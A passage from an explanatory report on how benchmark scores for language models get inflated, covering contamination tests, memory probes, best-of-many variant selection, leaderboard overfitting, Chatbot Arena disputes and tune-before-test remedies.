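Their own method starts with two fresh versions of each public item that keep its facts, numbers and answer. The observed gap then has two parts:

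observed gap = effect of exposure + effect of rewriting

To estimate the effect of rewriting, the researchers wrote a separate set of items that had never been public and rewrote them in the same way. Since no model could have seen these items, any gap on this control set must come from the rewriting or from chance. The method assumes that rewriting has nearly the same effect on both sets, and they report how the result changes if the effects differ.

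They tested five open models on 200 items each from GSM8K and ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and found no sign of contamination. But the test was unlikely to detect contamination even if it was present. When they simulated a 10-point advantage on the public wording, their rule for claiming contamination detected it in only 5% of tests on GSM8K and 11% on ARC. Even with 800 GSM8K items and 200 control items, the detection rate was 58%.

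A bigger problem is that a model can learn the answer to an item as well as its wording. Opoku and Banahene trained four small models on 100 GSM8K items and compared the change on those items with the change on 100 items they had left out. They repeated the experiment four times per model. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

| Model | Gain on the leaked wording | Gain on unseen paraphrases | Gap a paraphrase test would find |
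|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

The leak raised accuracy by 25 points on average, but a comparison with paraphrases would detect only 6 of those points, because the other 76% of the gain carried over to the paraphrases. The interval for that share is wide, from 50% to 113%. For StableLM, the difference would have the wrong sign.

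These models are tiny by current standards, and the leaked items made up a tenth of the training examples. A leak would make up a far smaller share of a large model's training data. The training also damaged OLMo, lowering its accuracy on the items left out by 34 points in one run, and OLMo's figure partly reflects that damage. The 76% therefore shouldn't be applied to M.

*LeakScale* (2026) also found that the effect of a deliberate leak persisted after changes to both the wording and the structure of the task. These results agree with experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, in which training on reworded MuSR items raised accuracy on the rest of the benchmark too.

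Multiple-choice items have an additional weakness if the evaluator rewrites the question but keeps the answer options. In another of Opoku and Banahene's experiments, a leak raised accuracy by 49 points on the original ARC items and by 51 points on the rewritten ones. The model had memorised the correct option, which was the same in both versions.

New problems with different answers are a stricter test, because a memorised answer no longer helps. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated this kind of test with 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. MaxxBench, another benchmark, contains versions of these tasks with small changes to the requirements or the starting code. The paper concludes that leading models may be overfitting to the familiar tasks. But a changed requirement can also make a task harder, and 89 tasks is a small sample. Without pairing each task with its changed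 version, the 95% interval for the gap in accuracy would extend about 14 points in each direction if accuracy were near 60%.

### Probing what a model remembers

Memory probes test whether a model can recall benchmark items. In a simple version, the evaluator cuts off an item partway through and asks the model to continue it. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems, most of which should have been impossible to solve.

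The researchers used two controls. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, completed only 3.8% of the MATH-500 problems, so the missing text was probably not easy to guess. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none and answered 2%, so it was probably not just unusually good at guessing missing text. When the researchers supplied 80% of each LiveMathBench problem, both models completed 5%, so a few completions don't prove that a model memorized the problems.

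The leak had already affected research on training methods. Several teams had reported that Qwen2.5 got better at mathematics even when its training rewarded answers at random. Wu and colleagues saw the same effect on MATH-500, but on newly generated arithmetic problems the model improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. They attribute the earlier gains to recalled answers, though the new problems were long arithmetic expressions, a different kind of task from the competition problems in MATH-500.

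Other probes withhold information that the model would need. OpenAI, for instance, probed SWE-bench Verified by looking for details of fixes that the prompts had not supplied. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a study in which models were given only a bug report and had to name the file containing the bug. Their accuracy reached 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on other projects. A well-written report can mention the file or make it easy to guess, so the comparison with other projects matters more than the 76% alone.

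*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeats a probe from a report on the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The report found signs that the model recalled grading rules that were not in the task instructions. If a rule is arbitrary enough, it is hard to explain how a model could know it without a leak.

The order of a benchmark's items can also help detect contamination. A model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order than to a random one. Oren and colleagues published a test based on this idea in 2024, and Opoku and Banahene recommend it to evaluators who want positive proof of contamination. The test requires the probabilities the model assigns to the text, and it would probably miss a leak in which the items were shuffled.

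Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, describe another probe that uses these probabilities, called CoDeC. It has four steps:

1. Measure how confidently the model predicts the text of an item.
2. Put another item from the same benchmark in front of it and measure again.
3. Record whether the model's confidence in the original item fell.
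4. Repeat for every item and report the percentage for which it fell.

An example from an unfamiliar benchmark usually helps the model by showing it the style and format. If the model has memorised the benchmark, the example adds little and can disrupt its recall. A high percentage is therefore a sign of contamination.

The researchers tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a dataset from the training data gets a higher score than one from outside it. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%. CoDeC's AUC was 99.9%, compared with 76% to 90% for three older methods.

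The datasets outside the training data were newer and often of a different type, such as recent benchmarks and news, which made the test easier than real use. Some of the separation could come from these differences between the texts. Other experiments support the method, since training a model on a dataset it hadn't seen before raised the score above 90%.

Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning sign of contamination. They recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark because, although most unseen datasets score below 20%, some reach 60%. A high score can also result from training on closely related material, so it does not prove that the benchmark itself was in the training data.

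CoDeC could easily miss a partial leak. Leaked answers to about 78 of B's items could account for 7 points of M's score. If M's confidence fell on all 78 and on 20% of the other items, its CoDeC score would be about 32%, far below the threshold. Like the perplexity method for estimating cutoffs, CoDeC can rarely be used on closed models.

Even if a model clearly recognises a question, that doesn't show how much contamination raised its score. Opoku and Banahene found that the small model Phi-3-mini was more confident on the public wording of ARC questions than on rewritten versions, but about equally accurate on both. The difference in confidence may be due to chance, since it was the only one of ten comparisons to reach significance. If it is real, the model recognised the public wording without getting more questions right.

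### How later training hides the traces

Most memory probes rely on a model responding differently to leaked items than to others, and later training can reduce that difference. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on half the questions from six benchmarks, along with worked solutions. This raised its average score to 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after the same kind of training without the leak. Some of the ten detection methods they tried distinguished the leaked questions from the others fairly well.

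The researchers then trained the model further with reinforcement learning on clean data, a normal step in building a reasoning model. One simple method's AUC fell from 75% to 61%, and the best method's fell from 89% to 80%. The model still scored 45.6%, while the version without the leak scored 40.5% after the same reinforcement learning. The model had become more confident on questions it had never seen, so the leaked ones stood out less.

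Leaks at the end of training were even harder to detect. When Wang, Li and colleagues trained four finished reasoning models on benchmark questions and solutions, average scores rose by about 3 to 12 points. Almost all the detection methods did little better than guessing. The models had become more confident on similar questions as well as the leaked ones.

All of this can happen by accident. If some of B's items had entered M's post-training data in May, ordinary reinforcement learning in June could have weakened the traces without removing the benefit to the score. A clean result from a memory probe would then be poor evidence that M had never trained on B.

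## Counting the attempts behind a reported score

A score can be too high even if no item has leaked and the model looked nothing up. Suppose model M's developer scored ten variants of M on benchmark B before the release, kept the one with the highest score and reported its score of 62%. The variants could be saved checkpoints, or one set of weights with ten different prompts. Because the developer chose the variant by its score on B, some of the 62% is probably luck.

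### The best of ten variants

Suppose all ten variants are equally good and would each get about 62% on an endless supply of similar items. On 500 items, each score has a standard error of

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 500) = 0.022

or 2.2 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the variants' errors are independent, the best of the ten scores therefore exceeds the true accuracy by about 3.3 points on average. A reported 62% would then suggest a true accuracy of 58.7%.

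The real figure is probably smaller, because all ten variants answer the same items. If B happens to have a lot of easy items, all ten scores rise together, which doesn't help any one variant stand out. Only items that some variants get right and others get wrong can do that. With independent errors, any two variants would differ on about 236 of the 500 items, but variants of one model usually agree much more than that. If any two differ on only 50 items (10%), the average excess is

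1.54 × √(0.10 / (2 × 500)) = 0.015

or 1.5 points.

| Variants tried | Average excess with independent errors | Average excess if any two differ on 50 items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 3.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 50 | 4.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 5.4 points | 2.5 points |

In practice some variants are better than others, so the winner's score reflects both ability and luck. Running the winner on new items of the same kind, rather than on B again, would show how much was luck, because B still contains the items that favoured it.

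### When each attempt builds on earlier scores

The calculation assumes that the developer chose all ten variants in advance. Developers usually look at one score before deciding what to try next, and this adaptive use of a test set can inflate scores much more.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), using data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Half the examples formed a training set and half a holdout set, a test set kept aside for checking. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%.

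Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that uses nothing but scores. It works on any test of yes-or-no questions with hidden answers:

1. Submit many answer sheets filled in at random.
2. Keep the sheets that score at least 50%.
3. Submit a final sheet with the majority answer of the kept sheets to each question.

Each kept sheet agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, voting with 200 random sheets on a 500-question test would produce a final sheet that scores about 64%, compared with about 56% for the best single sheet. On new questions, both methods would score 50%.

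When *k* submissions are fixed in advance and scored on *n* items, the error from picking the best one grows roughly as √(log *k* / *n*). When each submission can depend on the exact scores of earlier ones, the error can grow as √(*k* / *n*). Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the first error by about 1.7 and the second by 10.

No serious developer would submit random answers, but ordinary tuning is similar in one respect. A developer who combines every change that raised the score is also adding up small gains, some of which are due to luck.

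### Revealing less about a hidden test set

Both papers propose ways for the host of a hidden test set to reveal less about it. Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the holdout set:

1. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, return the training accuracy.
2. Otherwise, return the holdout accuracy plus noise and deduct one from a fixed budget.
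3. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

An analyst who isn't overfitting learns only that the training and holdout accuracies are close, so the number of holdout examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions asked, although it grows faster with the budget. Thresholdout prevented overfitting in the random-label experiment, but the accuracy it returned could be off by up to 4 points, the threshold in that test. Dwork and colleagues also used weaker settings than their proof requires.

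Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, is for leaderboards, where only a participant's best score matters:

1. Score the new submission on the hidden items.
2. If it beats the participant's best published score by more than a fixed step, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

If the published score rises only in steps of at least 2 points, it can rise at most about 50 times, however many submissions the participant makes, so the participant learns little about the hidden answers. For *k* submissions scored on *n* items, the worst-case error grows as (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3). Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 increases this error by less than 50%, compared with a tenfold increase when the host publishes every score.

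This guarantee is only useful for large test sets. With 500 items and 1,000 submissions, the expression comes to 0.24, so even with a constant factor of 1 it would allow an error of 24 points. The Ladder did much better in practice. Blum and Hardt tested a version that automatically sets the step to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. For two variants of M that differ on 50 items, the step would be 1.4 points. When they attacked this version on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, the reported scores were only slightly too high. The same kind of attack produced a large error under the rules of Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions.

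According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack on the Ladder that exploits the information in each new best score, and recommends publishing an estimate from a random resample of the items instead of the actual score.

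Neither algorithm could protect B, because its items and answers are public and M's developer can score as many variants as it likes without going through a host.

### Why repeated use has done less harm than feared

Despite these theoretical risks, studies of real test sets have found little adaptive overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image recognition benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

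A drop like this has three possible parts: overfitting to the old test set, a difference in difficulty between the old and new images, and chance. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 images, which put the margin of error at about 1 point and ruled out chance as the main cause. To separate the other two, the researchers compared many models. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so overfitting should have made their drops larger. Instead, the drops were smaller. On CIFAR-10 the relationship was

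new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

An improvement from 90% to 95% on the old test set therefore corresponded to one from about 79% to 88% on the new set. The models' ranking also barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. As evidence, they almost reproduced the original ImageNet accuracies by choosing only their easiest candidate images.

Contestants in a Kaggle competition see their scores on a public leaderboard throughout, but a separate test set, used only once, decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two rankings in 120 competitions and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also found that scores on the public leaderboard and the final test set generally move together, though with considerable variance.

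One reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that analysts who use the test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their best one are in effect following the Ladder by hand. Another possible reason comes from their data on a Kaggle competition with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. The best submissions got roughly the same items wrong, which leaves less room for luck to separate them.

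The agreement between submissions probably carries over to variants of one language model, but other conditions in these studies don't. The Kaggle competition used 3,600 examples for its public leaderboard, whereas a full year of the AIME mathematics competition has only 30 problems, split between two exams. With a true accuracy of 62% and independent errors, the best of ten scores on 30 problems would be almost 14 points too high on average.

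Kaggle contestants also know that a hidden test set will decide the winner, so overfitting hurts them. M's developer can publish its 62% without a second test. The competition's host has a record of every submission, but nobody outside M's developer would see the scores of the other nine variants.

Image classifiers also learned from a largely fixed training set, whereas language model developers choose their own training data and can add more of whatever resembles a benchmark. The image studies are good evidence that reusing a large test set doesn't have to ruin it, but we can't infer much from them about private attempts on a 500-item benchmark.

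### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about unreported attempts concerns Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena. Anyone can enter a prompt there, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model *i* a strength π and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

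A lead of 100 points on the Arena's scale means winning about 64% of votes, leaving out ties.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million of these battles, covering 243 models. They found that some companies could test several unreleased variants under anonymous names and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting the separate leaderboard for vision models. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, and academic labs tested none. The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

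To measure the benefit of several attempts, researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to a leaderboard. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer free to publish only the higher score would have gained from the noise. The larger model's two versions, by contrast, may really have differed in quality, and LMArena says helping developers find their best model is a good thing.

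The size of the gain from testing multiple variants is also in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported inconsistent figures, about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread between the simulated models arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

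The intervals for the identical copies allow a rough independent estimate, since they imply a standard error of about 11 points per score. If 27 variants were equally good and had independent errors of that size, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average. That's well below 100, and it would raise the win rate against an equal opponent only from 50% to about 53%. But the scores are so close together that a gain of this size could move a model up several places.

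The error also shrinks once a model is public, because new users vote on it and its early luck counts for less and less. This is an advantage over a fixed benchmark like B, where M's lucky items would remain in every later run.

### Unequal access to the Arena's data

A company with more variants on the Arena also receives more prompts from Arena users. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. All open models together, including those with only their weights public, had received 38.6%. LMArena objected to an earlier claim of 8.8% and said the correct share for open models was 40.9%. The 8.8% figure apparently covered only fully open-source models, so the two sides now nearly agree on the numbers.

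They still disagree about how valuable the data is. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on three mixtures of data. They tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, with another model as the judge. As a check, they also tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard against Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy on MMLU |
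|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human votes, so a doubled win rate there doesn't establish the same gain on the Arena itself. The experiment still shows that training on Arena prompts can greatly improve results on similar prompts without improving general knowledge. Some of the Arena's new prompts also repeat earlier ones. Of the prompts in a sample from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

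### The Llama 4 entry and the new rules

Meta's Llama 4 launch in April 2025 involved a different problem. The announcement, which Willison reproduces, gave a high score, 1417, for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, but Meta released a different version for download.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). AiNews reported that the public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it.

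Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised versions, and that Meta had labelled the model "experimental". But Meta had not said that the results didn't apply to the downloadable version. Fresh votes would not have fixed this, because they would have gone to the same customised model.

The Arena has changed its rules in stages. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), from May 2025 a score was "provisional" if more than ten variants had been tested at once. It stayed provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes after its release. The site also promised to publish a list of retired models.

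By April 2026, the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) had dropped the threshold of ten. Arena now treats the score of any model tested anonymously before its release as preliminary until it has enough new votes. A developer who wants a score listed before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical.

Singh and colleagues called for a limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and for permanent publication of every result. Arena has adopted neither. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer can still test several private variants and withdraw any of them, and Arena shares their results only with the developer. The fresh votes remove most of the luck from the reported score, but readers still can't learn how many variants a developer tried.

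### Entering the same model twice

Developers can also gain from extra attempts that are fully public. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a company enters several copies of one model. Each copy gets its own random set of votes, and the company benefits from whichever copy ranks highest. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

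The researchers also ran simulations based on the Arena's scores from 1 January 2026, treating those scores as the models' true quality. Some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. The gains were larger on leaderboards with fewer votes per pair of models. Small errors matter because the models are closely matched. When the researchers wrote the paper, the top model beat the 20th only 58% of the time.

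A proposed remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank requires each company to rank its own models. If a model scores higher than one its company ranked above it, the site lowers its score to match. Suppose Cohere had ranked its two identical copies in advance, with copy A first. If A scores 1069 and B scores 1052, nothing changes. If A scores 1052 and B scores 1069, the site lowers B to 1052. Either way, the company's best result is A's score, so it gains almost nothing by adding B.

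The site doesn't need to detect copies for the method to work, which would be hard if a company made small changes to each one. But a company may not know which of its models is best, and a wrong ranking can lower a good model's score. A company may also have a reason to misreport its ranking. If its best open model could win the leaderboard for open models, the company might rank it above a better closed model, so that an unluckily low score for the closed model couldn't lower the open model's score. Hays and colleagues propose variants that ignore the company's ranking when the votes make the order clear, or that apply it separately on each leaderboard.

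They don't count private testing as a problem if the public ranking uses only new votes, which supports LMArena's argument about fresh data. Entering one model at several effort levels, which control how much computation it uses on an answer, also differs from entering copies. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists claude-opus-5.5-max and claude-opus-5.5-high as separate entries. Users may want to compare these settings, but each one gives the developer another chance at a high rank.

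### Choosing the harness and the comparison scores

On coding benchmarks, developers can similarly vary the prompts, tools, time limits, retries and effort level when they set up the harness, then report the combination with the highest score. Some of the gain is real, because a better harness helps a model solve more tasks, but the rest is luck, as with M's ten variants.

Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, examined the scores that four companies published in the same week of September 2026. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the launch figures were:

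| Developer | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% |

These scores are hard to rank because they don't come from one experiment. Google and Meta took their competitors' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard. OpenAI's comparison table matches Anthropic's so closely on other benchmarks that Marie concludes OpenAI copied some of the figures. The top three scores are also within 1.7 points of each other, and a single score near 75% would have a standard error of 1.9 points even on a benchmark with 500 tasks.

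Marie sees nothing wrong with reusing a published score if the source is clear and the test conditions match. The comparison becomes unfair when a company tunes the harness and uses the highest effort level for its own model, but takes an older or lower-effort result for a competitor. In one case Marie cites, changing only the harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points.

Results for the same models on AutomationBench, another of the benchmarks in these announcements, show how much depends on the setup:

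| Model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Opus 5 is ahead in both, but the scores in Meta's table are about twice as high. Suppose a new model scored 40% under Meta's conditions. It would be behind both models in a fair comparison. If its developer used Anthropic's figures for the competitors, it would appear to lead by 13 points, even though each number was accurate. That is far more than picking the best of ten variants could produce.

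M's evaluator should therefore ask how many variants, harnesses and effort levels the developer tried on B before reporting 62%, and how the developer obtained any competitors' scores. If the developer won't say, the evaluator can run M and its competitors under the same conditions. This would correct an unfair comparison, but M would keep any advantage it gained from being chosen for its score on those 500 items.

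## Weighing what developers gain from a high score

The evaluator knows only what the developer of model M discloses about how it trained the model and how many variants it tried on benchmark B. How much the evaluator should rely on those disclosures depends partly on how much the developer gains from the 62% score and whether it had a reason to train for B.

### What a high score can buy

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, note that model comparisons have moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blog posts, where developers highlight results on selected benchmarks. Ganhotra adds that the trade press reports the scores as proof that a model is ready for business use.

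Customers pay attention to benchmark scores. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. SaaStr, a publication for software companies, describes what is probably the same survey, by the investment firm a16z. In that account, buyers use benchmarks such as LM Arena as a first filter, so a high score can get a model onto the shortlist. Buyers then make the final choice on other factors, and security and cost have become more important relative to accuracy.

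*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports another a16z survey, of 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Average spending on language models had risen from about $4.5 million to $7 million in two years. But 81% of the companies were using or testing at least three families of models, and 65% preferred to buy from established suppliers where they could. The article doesn't discuss benchmark scores, and a16z, which invests in OpenAI, did not use a random sample. The survey gives a rough sense of how much money is at stake, but it doesn't measure how much revenue an extra benchmark point brings in.

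A buyer who relies on a single score may also get poor value. Gans (2026) argues in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that providers should report performance by task category, so that organisations can reweight the results to match their own work.

Benchmarks have influenced research funding too. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), leading AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods on a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The result helped cause a long decline in funding, which ended after a neural network won on ImageNet in 2012.

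Economists have begun to study the link between benchmark scores and investment in AI, as in Chan's *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (2026). If investors use scores to choose between companies, they may fund the wrong one when developers can raise their scores without real progress. A high rank may also help with hiring, but this is a guess.

### Preparing for a type of test

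These rewards can distort scores even if none of a benchmark's items leak. A developer can use test-task training, which means training a model on the kind of task a benchmark contains without using its items. For example, many of B's items are bug-fixing tasks, so M's developer could write 10,000 practice tasks in the same format without taking any from B.

Some of the benefit would be real, because a model that practises fixing bugs gets better at it. But the model may also learn habits that help only on the test, such as laying out its answers in the way B's scoring software is most likely to accept.

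Suppose the practice raises M's score on B by 6 points. If M also does 5 points better at fixing its users' bugs, the practice was mostly useful preparation. If it does only 1 point better, most of the gain is specific to B. The developer may not know which happened, and may not have meant to game anything. Test-task training therefore falls between honest preparation and gaming, and whether a developer broke a rule doesn't determine what the score means.

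*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on work in a command-line terminal. It checked for exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. A search like this can find copied or reworded items, but it can't measure how much of a gain on Terminal-Bench would carry over to other terminal work.

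### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt proposed a remedy in their study of test-task training, first circulated in 2024. They compared older and newer open models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark. The newer models scored higher than older ones pretrained with the same amount of computation, which looked like progress in how developers build models.

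The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each task and tested them all again. The newer models' advantage largely disappeared, probably because their developers had already given them practice at this type of question and the older models caught up once they had it too. The newer models really could answer more of the questions before this fine-tuning, but that advantage was easy to add with training, so it was poor evidence of a better underlying model. The newer models may still have been ahead on other kinds of task.

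*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) describes later work on this remedy, now known as tune-before-test. In 2025, Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt applied it to many benchmarks. Model rankings became consistent across benchmarks, and a few underlying factors explained most of the differences in scores. Consistent rankings are more useful but not necessarily right, because fine-tuning may favour the models that learn quickly from it on every benchmark.

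The remedy would be awkward to apply to B, which has 500 test items and no training set. Its makers could write new practice tasks or set aside half of the items for training. Setting aside half would leave 250 items for testing and raise the standard error of M's score from 2.2 points to 3.1. The evaluator would also need M's weights, or a fine-tuning service from its developer. The same practice can also affect models differently. In Opoku and Banahene's experiments, fine-tuning damaged one of the small models.

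### Competition on a leaderboard as a game

Chen and colleagues ask whether tune-before-test would also change what developers do, once they know that the evaluator will use it. They model a leaderboard as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the others respond:

1. The benchmark's designer announces an amount of benchmark-specific training, Δ, that every model will receive before the test. On an ordinary benchmark, Δ is zero.
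2. Each developer decides how much extra training of this kind, *e*, to add. All of them decide at the same time.
3. The leaderboard ranks the models by score. A model's score depends on its underlying quality, θ, and on its total benchmark-specific training, Δ + *e*.
4. Each developer receives a reward *R* that depends on its rank, and pays the cost *c* of its extra training.

Developer *i*'s payoff is therefore

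U_i = R_rank(i) − c(e_i)

The designer wants the ranking to match the models' underlying quality, with as little effort spent on tuning as possible. The developers know the quality of every model, but the designer doesn't.

The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could gain by changing only its own. They assume that a better model scores higher after the same amount of training, that extra training helps less and less, and that the additional training a weaker model needs to reach the same score as a better one never shrinks as that score rises.

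Under these assumptions, the only possible equilibrium is for nobody to add any training for the benchmark. If extra training doesn't move the lowest-ranked model up, its developer would do better to save the money. The developer of the next model up then has nothing to defend against, so it saves its money too, and the same reasoning applies to each model up to the top. With no extra training, the models rank by quality.

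This equilibrium exists only if passing the next model costs at least as much as it brings in. For every rank *r* from the second down,

c(e_r) ≥ R_(r−1) − R_r

where *e_r* is the least extra training with which the model at rank *r* would pass the one above it.

Suppose M is second on B, just behind a better model N. First place is worth $5 million more than second, and M's developer could take it by spending $1 million on practice tasks. The condition fails, so M's developer trains for B. N's developer then pays to regain the lead, and the two keep raising their spending until M's developer gives up, because N can reach any given score with less training. N's developer then no longer needs the extra training, so it stops too. M can now take the lead again for $1 million, so no combination of choices is stable.

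The researchers' abstract goes further than their theorem in saying that current benchmarks in general have no equilibrium. The theorem proves this only where some model can profitably pass its neighbour. Whether that is true of a given benchmark is an empirical question. The theorem also covers only definite choices of effort. If developers randomised, as bidders in some auctions do, a different kind of equilibrium could exist, and the theorem doesn't establish how it would rank the models.

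The condition is easiest to violate when models have similar scores. Chen and colleagues mention older benchmarks on which most leading models do well, and new ones so hard that nearly all do badly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes tests of professional work, including tax and legal reasoning, on which as little as 3 percentage points separates the top 15 models. A small amount of practice could move a model several places on such a benchmark.

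### Which benchmark designs reduce the incentive

A developer's incentive to overtake a rival depends more on the difference in reward between neighbouring ranks than on the size of the top reward. If only first place is rewarded, the incentive is concentrated at the top, and if the first ten places are rewarded equally, it is concentrated around tenth place. When rewards fall gradually from rank to rank, no developer has much reason to put resources into moving up one place. But customers and investors set most of these rewards, so benchmark designers can influence developers mainly through the test itself.

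Tune-before-test helps because once every model has been tuned, extra training raises scores much less. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and fitted curves to the results, using model size as a proxy for quality. Without shared tuning, 18 extra training steps, or 144 examples, would be enough to change the ranking. After every model had received 3,000 steps, changing it would take at least another 384,668, a figure extrapolated from the fitted curves.

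Much less shared tuning may be enough to remove the incentive. In the fitted curves, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer grows with the logarithm of the training, and it grows faster for the better model. Call the ratio of the two growth rates γ, with the weaker model's on top. If both models have the same floor and ceiling, the extra training that the weaker one needs is

e(Δ) = (1 + e(0)) × (1 + Δ)^(1/γ) − (1 + Δ)

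For one pair of models, the researchers estimate that *e*(0) is 13.7 steps and γ is 0.33. After four steps of shared tuning, the weaker model would need about 1,900 more steps to catch up. If a higher rank were worth no more than the cost of 1,000 steps, the weaker model's developer would not do this extra tuning. These estimates are rough, since 13.7 is below the 18 steps the same paper gives as the minimum for any pair.

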